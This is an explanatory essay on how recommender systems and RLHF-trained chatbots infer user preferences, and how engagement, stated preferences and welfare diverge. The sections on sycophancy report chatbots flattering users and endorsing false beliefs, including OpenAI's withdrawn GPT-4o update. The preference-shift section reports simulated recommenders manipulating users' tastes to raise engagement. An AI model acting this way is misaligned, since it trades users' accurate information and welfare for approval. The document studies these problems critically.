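
### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl, thinking that the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

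In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self thinks ahead, and also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
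- W is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she gets nothing from the clips and loses W on every further one. The impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore

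items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If her expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. The table shows invented cases with v = 1.6 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
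| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

If her sessions grew from five clips to eight, the app's staff could not tell from that whether her welfare had risen to 4.8 or fallen to zero. If the cause was moreishness and the staff kept increasing it, her sessions would keep getting longer until she suddenly stopped coming. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

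Suppose that making clips more moreish also makes them better, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. As p rises, her welfare increases from 3 to a peak of 4 when p is 0.5 and she watches six clips. It falls back to 3 when p is 0.75 and reaches zero when p is about 0.87, where her sessions are longest, at about 11.5 clips. Staff who aimed for longer sessions would help her at first and then harm her.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and Kleinberg and colleagues state it openly. The model proves that longer sessions can accompany lower welfare, but it contains no data about real users, so it can't show how often this happens.

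### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap among real users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter.

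Overall, people wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than those from the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement ranking's tweets left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Time spent clearly favours the engagement ranking, while stated preferences favour it only slightly overall and go against it for politics. These differences are small, and they don't show that people disliked what they read. The engagement ranking's tweets made readers a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Enjoying a tweet also differs from wanting to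 see more like it, since someone might enjoy a vicious joke about a politician and still wish the feed had fewer of them.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty that each person had read. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those ranked by engagement. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds more one-sided.

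A small change avoided much of this problem. When several tweets tied, the researchers kept the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also meant the ranking no longer depended only on what users said they wanted.

Participants had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. They might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Nobody used the new timeline, so the audit can't show whether people would have been happier with it or would have stopped using Twitter. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological tweets, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

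### Quick choices and learned bias

Kleinberg and colleagues describe an impulsive self that acts before the reflective self can. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied one possible result: people may favour their own group more when they choose quickly. An algorithm that learns from quick choices would then learn a stronger bias than people show when they have time to think.

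In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a stranger's name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Unhurried people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 3.1 points for rushed people.

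The researchers trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films with own-group names 2.7 places higher on average than the rest, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment with 753 white men supports the idea less well. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when rushed, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. The algorithms still ranked own-group films higher, by 1.9 places when trained on unhurried choices and 3.3 when trained on rushed ones.

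A ranking can magnify a small difference because it uses only the order of the predictions. Suppose twenty films are equally good, and an algorithm predicts that people will pick each of the ten with own-group names 18 per cent of the time and each of the others 17 per cent of the time. All ten own-group films go to the top, and the average gap between the groups is ten places. The algorithm sorts by the one-point difference even if it is due to chance, so a clear gap in the ranking is not independent evidence that the people who made the choices were biased.

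Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and, for each post from a person among the first sixty posts in their News Feed, rated how much they wanted to see it. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. Users' stated preferences showed little sign of the same bias.

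The researchers found no detectable bias in "People You May Know", the list in which Facebook suggests new friends. This fits the idea that quick behaviour is the problem, because users in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers had no access to Facebook's code. They also asked a different question about suggested friends, namely how familiar each person was. Someone can know a former colleague well and have no wish to hear from him again, so the audit's results for the two systems are not directly comparable.

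For 104 American users, the researchers also recorded recent likes, reactions and comments. People from the user's own group wrote 44.7 per cent of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts Facebook showed, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten posts the user had responded to. A system that learned only from responses would overestimate how much these users wanted to hear from their own group.

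Reflection does not always remove favouritism. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference gave people relatively more posts from their political allies. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, unlike some of the racial and religious bias on Facebook. If so, asking people what they want would strengthen political favouritism even as it corrected some racial and religious bias.

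### Controls, surveys and written requests

A platform could let users choose how it ranks items instead of inferring what they want. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tests whether this makes people better off. Schleef first measures participants' preferences, then has them make choices with the help of personalised recommendations. When the algorithm serves only the user's interests, people choose options with higher expected value. Measuring preferences beforehand provides a standard that doesn't depend on what people later click. Social media companies rarely have such a standard. People who compare algorithms carefully in an experiment may also never open the settings menu at home.

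*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, lists as open problems how to design controls that people will use and how to get feedback that doesn't come from behaviour. It also points out that feeling in control is different from having control. Several of these researchers work for companies that run recommender systems, including Meta, Google and Spotify.

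People could also describe what they want in their own words. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) assumes that people form preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves, and treats natural language as a way to represent those preferences. A student who writes "short lectures, nothing after midnight" gives the app information it could hardly get from her likes. But this is still a stated preference, and her later choices may not match it.

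Another approach is to aim for welfare directly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) considers systems that suggest places to go. If someone would gain 10 units of welfare from an evening at a distant restaurant but lose 12 on the journey, she is better off staying at home, however well the restaurant suits her taste. Under one of the paper's rules, the system recommends an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the journey, and otherwise recommends nothing or suggests something safer. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation.

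A large field experiment suggests that ordinary personalisation helps customers. According to Uğurel and Yabe, Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. They measured these gains as consumer surplus, roughly the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from choices, so the result may not convince anyone who doubts that choices show what is good for people.

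### Recommenders that change what they measure

A recommender also influences the behaviour it learns from. If an app shows a jazz listener mostly pop, she will play more pop, and the app will record a growing preference for it. She may also come to like pop more. If people who like pop are easier to please, an app designed to maximise engagement over months could then do better by shifting her taste towards pop than by recommending the jazz she already likes.

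*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such changes before a company releases a new system. It represents a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers, and an item's value depends on how well its features match those preferences. A neural network learns from past recommendations and choices to estimate the user's preferences at the next step. The researchers can then simulate a new recommender by having the network predict a choice, adding that choice to the user's history and repeating.

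One method judges predicted changes in a user's preferences by comparing them with two baselines, which it treats as fairly safe. The first is the preferences she started with. The second is the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The system is then trained to choose items that suit her current preferences and would also have suited her under both baselines. This penalises it for changing her preferences in ways that would not be expected under either baseline.

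The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated histories. The short-sighted system considers only the next choice, while the long-term ones plan ahead.

| How well the items suit | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

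The long-term system gained engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and its choices would not have suited their starting preferences. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised system's choices suited users' starting preferences better than their current ones, which hints at the opposite danger of keeping people's preferences fixed. Carroll and colleagues warn that nobody should want a system that tries to do this.

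The researchers got these scores by training and testing on simulated users, whose preferences they knew exactly. A company would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers relied on them too, the penalised system still did better, but the estimates for the unpenalised one were too high. Its three scores add up to about 6.3, while the network's estimate was 8.9.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, and the researchers deliberately designed the environment to reward manipulation. The simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. This fairly tests whether the method can detect a manipulative system, but it doesn't show how common such systems are. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera write in *From Monolith to Mosaic* that simulations often assume all users choose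 in the same way, which overlooks how much real users differ.

Studies of real users have so far produced less dramatic results. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others, published in 2023, which found that the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other political party over periods of up to three months. That is reassuring about one attitude over a fairly short time, but the experiment did not test whether people's tastes had changed. It also could not detect any effect that ranking has on everyone at once by changing what people choose to post.

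### Taste, belief or habit

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that by "preference" they mean only a hidden quantity that accounts for a user's behaviour at a given moment. If the jazz listener now plays pop, their method would record a shift in preference, but she could have switched for several reasons. She may enjoy pop more than she did. She may still prefer jazz but wrongly believe that the app has hardly any. Or she may press the first button on the screen out of habit.

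The simulation by Carroll and colleagues mixes belief and taste by having users' beliefs change their tastes. The simulated users form beliefs about what the recommender will show them in future, then move towards preferences that those recommendations would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be more complicated, since people's beliefs about the world will also affect their choices.

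The app's makers could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, as with the student's clips. For example, they could tell the listener how much jazz the app has, or move the pop button. The best response would depend on the cause. If she was misinformed, they should correct her belief rather than penalise the recommender for changing her taste, which would leave the mistake in place.

### A missing theory of welfare

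In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers commonly say that these systems estimate what users prefer and use the estimates to recommend things that are good for them. This justification assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck say that most of this research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and relies instead on economic ideas that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have undermined.

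Treating clicks as evidence that a recommender benefits its users requires two inferences, and both can fail. The inference from a click to a preference fails when a student watches a clip because she wrongly thinks it will help her revise. The inference from a preference to welfare fails when a drug user still wants a drug he no longer enjoys. Both inferences can be in doubt even if the recommender predicts every click correctly.

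Khosrowi and Beck make this charge against most, but not all, of the field. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and Uğurel and Yabe define welfare as the benefit of an outing minus its cost. We can dispute either answer, but both are explicit. The charge applies better when designers add likes to minutes watched and call the total "what the user prefers".

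An engineer can reply that behaviour is the data a platform has. Users produce a great deal of it without extra effort, and it predicts fairly well what they will do next. Milli and colleagues accept that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether from surveys or from buttons such as "do not recommend", and that engagement therefore remains the main target for ranking. Recommendations can also be useful without a theory of welfare. As Stray and colleagues point out, people can't search for news they haven't heard about. Most people would presumably rather have an imperfect personalised feed than a random one.

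This is a good reason to use behaviour as evidence of a preference, but not to treat it as the preference itself. A system can predict clicks accurately without having learned what people prefer. Platforms may not need many survey answers to do better. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample to learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want to, then adjusting everyone's rankings accordingly. Without a survey, engineers could compare quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with more deliberate behaviour, such as writing a comment.

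If the student watches fifty clips a night and answers one survey question a month, the app records about 1,500 views for each answer. One answer a month is too few to learn much about her. But if 100,000 people do the same, their answers are probably enough to learn whether viewers generally think watching pranks after midnight is worth their time.

Stated preferences can also conflict with use, which is a harder problem for the engineer. If the student asks for lectures and the app shows them, she may close it and watch pranks on a rival's app. The company would then lose a viewer, and she would still not be revising or sleeping. Its engineers could ask her the next morning which evening she would rather repeat, but she would be judging from memory, as the students who put their hands in cold water did.

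## What alignment training records as a preference

Chatbot makers often pay people to say which of two outputs is better, which a video app's staff seldom do. They use the results in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want or as the systems should. Suppose the student asks a chatbot at midnight whether watching short clips counts as revision. The chatbot could answer (A) that clips are a great way to learn and she should be proud of working so late, or (B) that clips will teach her very little and sleep would probably help her more. A rater, usually a paid worker rather than the student, reads both answers and picks one.

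### From a comparison to a score

Engineers use thousands of these comparisons to train the reward model that scores the chatbot's answers. They commonly assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. When A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so A should win 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent, of comparisons. When it is higher by 2, A should win 88 per cent. The same rule of noisily rational choice gave the commuter an 88 per cent chance of taking the train.

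Engineers train the reward model by adjusting it until the choices raters made are as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Many pairs get only one or a few ratings, so the reward model has to learn which features winning answers tend to share. These may include accuracy and clarity, but also length or praise.

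The size of the gap between two scores depends on how consistently raters choose, not how much they care. If 99 raters in 100 slightly prefer an answer with shorter paragraphs, it leads by about 4.6. If 73 raters mildly prefer A and the other 27 think it would do the student real harm, A still leads by 1. In a circle like the hiring committee's, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 73 to 27, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50-50 split in every comparison. Equal scores may therefore hide the fact that the raters' choices don't form a ranking.

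Engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), engineers usually try to maximise the reward while limiting how far the chatbot departs from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, a penalty weight k sets this limit, and ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap ÷ k), where the gap is the first answer's reward score minus the second's.

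Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 55 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.2. If the chatbot gave each answer equally often before training and k is 0.1, training raises the odds of the agreeable one to exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot now gives it 88 per cent of the time. The film rankings magnified small differences in a similar way.

### Three ways to get 73 per cent

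The reward model would give A the same lead of 1 over B in each of three cases. The raters' tastes may be divided, with 73 always liking encouragement and 27 always liking bluntness. Every rater may slightly prefer A but sometimes pick B because they are tired or rushed. Or all the raters may want the student to get the more accurate answer, while 73 of them wrongly believe that clips are a good way to revise.

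| Why A wins 73 per cent | Raters who repeat their choice when asked again | A's share once raters know that clips don't help | What would serve the raters' aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided tastes | 100% | 73% | A for some people, B for others |
| Noise in a shared taste | 61% | 73% | A for everyone |
| False belief | 100% | 0% | B for everyone |

The 61 per cent is the chance of picking A twice or B twice, 0.73² + 0.27². The table describes pure cases, but real ratings probably mix all three. Engineers could begin to separate them by repeating some comparisons and by telling some raters the facts first. Collecting more single comparisons would not help, for much the same reason that the commuter's choices alone could not show what she wanted.

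### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, is a good test of the method because people may like an answer that is false or bad for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines it narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. Other researchers also include flattery and approval of the user's actions.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". According to its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal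 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some expert testers had felt the new model was slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

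A thumbs-up is as ambiguous as a rater's choice, and the person who clicks it may be someone the chatbot has just praised. But the episode is weaker evidence against comparisons than it might seem, because users were rating single answers, and OpenAI did not explain how it produced the main signal, which had apparently restrained the flattery. OpenAI also changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of each change's effect. Comparisons are still partly to blame, since OpenAI includes users' side-by-side preferences among the measures in such trials, and the trial gave no clear warning.

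### Ratings, judgement and conduct

Several experiments have compared how people rate flattering answers with how those answers affect them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested eleven models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. On average, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

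The researchers then had 804 people imagine they had written one such post and read an AI answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got approval differed from those who got disapproval.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
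| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may therefore have preferred approval to condemnation but not to fair advice. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

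Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report a more reassuring result. They had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, people either decided without help, talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

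Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. It probably brought people's choices closer together because even one-sided advice included points they had overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together less, and people found it less useful and enjoyable.

This experiment included a group that got no advice, which the experiments on conflicts lacked. But most of its decisions did not threaten anyone's opinion of themselves. Someone choosing how much to save has less reason to want praise than someone who has just fallen out with a friend, so both sets of results may be correct for their own kind of question.

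In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model that differed in their instructions. They told one to put accuracy before agreement and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. On factual questions where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version without special instructions and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

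Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale for respect, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. For satisfaction, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 and the uninstructed one 4.41. Neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the uninstructed one. In a separate study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they were writing, and the quality of the final emails did not reliably differ between versions.

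These instructions changed warmth as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the coldness rather than the contradiction. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in their study rated a correct answer below a wrong one. Their study and Conlon and Schwardmann's both suggest that people do not want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be about as validating as users like. If so, training on ratings might keep sycophancy near its present level, whether or not that level is good for users.

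Some evidence also supports the false-belief explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the approving AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices solving technical problems, describes a participant who misdiagnosed a problem. When a less sycophantic chatbot corrected the diagnosis, the participant dismissed the correction, ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. A low rating like this comes from someone who wants an accurate answer but is wrong about which answer is accurate.

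### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment even when raters know the facts. If people construct preferences from reasons and values, a comparison records only the result. One rater may choose A because it is kind, and another because it is short. Either reason might have led to a different choice if the student had asked the same question a month before the exam.

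A reward model scores the question and the answer together, so it can learn that kindness matters more in some conversations than in others if raters have compared enough similar conversations. In an unfamiliar conversation, it has to extrapolate from features of the answers raters preferred earlier. Without the raters' reasons, it may extrapolate from the wrong features.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. But the preferences of a general-purpose assistant's users change and conflict across contexts, so they propose aligning such an assistant with standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For example, a good tutor corrects a pupil's mistakes even if the pupil would enjoy the lesson more without corrections. By this standard, an answer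 that corrects a mistake is better than one that doesn't, however many raters like the second.

They also distinguish a judgement about one standard from a preference all things considered. If engineers ask whether answer A or B is less harmful, a rater can pick B and still prefer A overall. Adding her reply to a dataset of general preferences misrepresents it.

A standard for how assistants should behave is partly a preference too, because people would have to say which standards they accept. But they would be choosing a rule for many cases and giving reasons that others could challenge, rather than reacting to one flattering answer. The harder problem is that roles leave a lot open. Tutors should correct mistakes, but it is unclear whether they should tell an adult to go to bed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not a decisive argument, and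 leave much of this to future negotiation.

### Thick values and changing preferences

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to represent the reasons behind people's preferences. They argue that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. A woman who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. They are also dissatisfied with writing values down in ordinary language and relying on an AI model to interpret them, because the text has no fixed structure for reasoning about new cases.

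Their alternative is "thick" models of value, which would include why something matters and how it relates to other things that matter. Such a model should separate values from passing tastes and addictions, represent shared norms, and apply the reasons for a value to new situations. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. "Full-stack" means that companies, markets and governments should preserve such values too. At present, they argue, a user's wish for connection becomes engagement for the app, active users for the company and revenue for the market.

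Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The models also require someone to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues would use what most people recognise as legitimate, such as love or keeping promises, but a minority's deepest commitment may look like a fad to everyone else.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran focus on how preferences change. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They treat a person's preferences and beliefs as separate quantities that both change as she uses an AI system. Answer A might make the student believe that clips help, or make her enjoy them more, and their model records these two effects separately. The model also separates what the system does from how its designers have it present information.

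Kanwal and Tran want a system to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. Suppose the student's wish for clips conflicts with her goal of passing, and this conflict measures 0.4 a night on some scale. If every night counts equally, the total for a week is 2.8. A limit of 2 would rule out a chatbot strategy that produced this much conflict but allow one that kept it to 0.2 a night, or 1.4 a week.

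Another limit requires that the person endorse what happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end. A chatbot might meet this requirement by persuading the student not to care about exams, so Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs. They reject a stricter rule from other researchers, which allows only actions at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in question, because it would often recommend doing nothing.

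Kanwal and Tran call *Full-Stack Alignment* largely descriptive, with no mechanism for training a system to respect thick values. Their own proposal is closer to a mechanism, but it is only a sketch. Engineers would have to estimate hidden preferences, beliefs and well-being from what people say and do, and someone would have to set the limits. The two proposals fit together fairly well, since Edelman and colleagues focus mainly on what a system should represent, and Kanwal and Tran on how the system may change what it represents. Neither paper shows that its approach would have made GPT-4o less sycophantic.

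### The case for comparisons

Comparisons take little time, and people can make them even when they couldn't write a good answer or state a rule. For example, it would have been hard to write a formula for a good backflip. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The method also produces models that people find more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This evidence is partly circular, because raters supplied the training data and also judged the results. But the trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a separate benchmark. Their training included examples of good answers as well as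 comparisons, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparisons alone.

A defender of preferences can add that any other alignment target must also come from people. Someone has to say what a good tutor does, or which values matter to her, and she may be biased, badly informed or eager to please the interviewer. Edelman and colleagues argue that engineers also need some idea of what people value before they can choose useful questions about preferences, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of options. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, they need to know that it shows up in choices between honesty and kindness. Both points seem right, so engineers face the difficulty of asking people and need a theory of what matters, whether or not preferences are the target.

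### Changing the question or changing the target

Quan Cheng (*Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, 2026) argues that no amount of extra data will fix sycophancy, because the question "which is better?" mixes accuracy with tone, helpfulness and much else. Cheng proposes asking what is wrong with an answer instead. On this view, errors such as a false statement or a broken safety rule can each be checked separately, so a list of them can gradually rule out bad answers. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may be hard to handle this way.

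The proposal offers no new experiments, and much of the evidence it cites for learning from mistakes comes from mathematics, where an answer key identifies the mistakes. Without an answer key, people can mislabel a correct answer as a mistake, as the novice who rejected a correct diagnosis would have done. Prohibitions can also conflict, as when a chatbot can't warn one person without revealing another's secret.

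Better definitions would fix part of the existing method. Engineers could ask raters separately which answer is more accurate, which they would enjoy more and which a good tutor would give. They could also check facts before asking, and repeat some questions to measure noise. Bradley and Terry's formula works for any of these comparisons, because it doesn't require the winner to be the answer people prefer.

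As with the video app, engineers would still need weights to combine separate scores into one decision. Suppose A leads B by 1 for enjoyment and trails it by 2 for accuracy. If enjoyment has a weight of w and accuracy 1 − w, A has the higher total when w is more than two-thirds. Defining what each score measures does not determine w. The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists instructions, interests and values, as well as preferences, as possible targets for alignment, and choosing among them is a moral decision, as is choosing w.

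To address sycophancy, then, engineers have to change the target as well as the wording, though they can keep much of the training process. They could train one reward model on general preferences and another on fact-checked judgements of what a good tutor would say, then randomly assign students to chatbots trained with each. If the second group learned more, the tutor's standard would be the better target by at least one measure.

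## Finer classifications of preference and what each can settle

Ashton and Franklin left a full taxonomy of preferences to future work, but they gave part of one in the same paper, sorting preferences by how people feel about having them. Other researchers sort preferences by what leads to a choice and what follows from it, or by what an AI system ought to aim for. These schemes are useful for different questions, so a designer has to know which question she is asking before she chooses a scheme.

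### Guilty pleasures

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin combine the question of whether a person likes something with the question of whether they like that fact about themselves.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel this way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
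| Sorry to feel this way | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A man who hates exercise but wishes he didn't has a guilty hatred, while a woman who hates gossip and is proud of it has a righteous one.

Two viewers may both rate prank videos at 8 out of 10, although one is content with the habit and the other wants to be rid of it. A recommender that records only ratings will treat the two viewers alike. Ashton and Franklin also ask whether people who like something guiltily tend to like different things from people who simply like it. They don't answer, but if they do, even a company that cares only about clicks has a reason to record whether a viewer's liking is guilty.

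The table has no place for someone who has never wondered whether she ought to like peanut butter, and most people have probably never wondered this about most of their tastes. It also leaves out wanting without liking. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and wants not to crave it. If he no longer enjoys the drug, he is still as divided as someone with a guilty pleasure. A designer would therefore need to ask people how they feel about their cravings as well as their tastes.

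Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. In their example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what a man wants for lunch but not his wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. But a wish to be healthy is a preference about health. The meta-preference would be a wish not to enjoy burgers, and a man can care about his health while being happy to enjoy them. The example therefore shows that long-term goals are stable, which is slightly different from showing that meta-preferences are.

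A meta-preference also shouldn't always take priority. In their 2022 paper on preference change, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may wish she didn't love it, but that wish is a poor reason for her dance school to stop sending her the timetable.

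### Wishing to like something else

Ashton and Franklin treat preferences about one's future preferences as a separate category, which they call "conative preferences". For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. The term "conative" is confusing here because every desire is conative in the usual sense. They admit that the difference from other meta-preferences seems slight, but the two can differ, since someone can be embarrassed by her love of soap operas without wanting to lose it.

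A recommender would fail a man who hopes to outgrow his dislike of mushrooms if it strengthened that dislike. It would also fail him if it stopped showing him mushroom recipes because he skips them all, since he would then be stuck with the dislike. Ashton and Franklin therefore object to the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed for shifting users' preferences away from a baseline. Some users welcome the shift, and no analysis of its causes can show which ones do.

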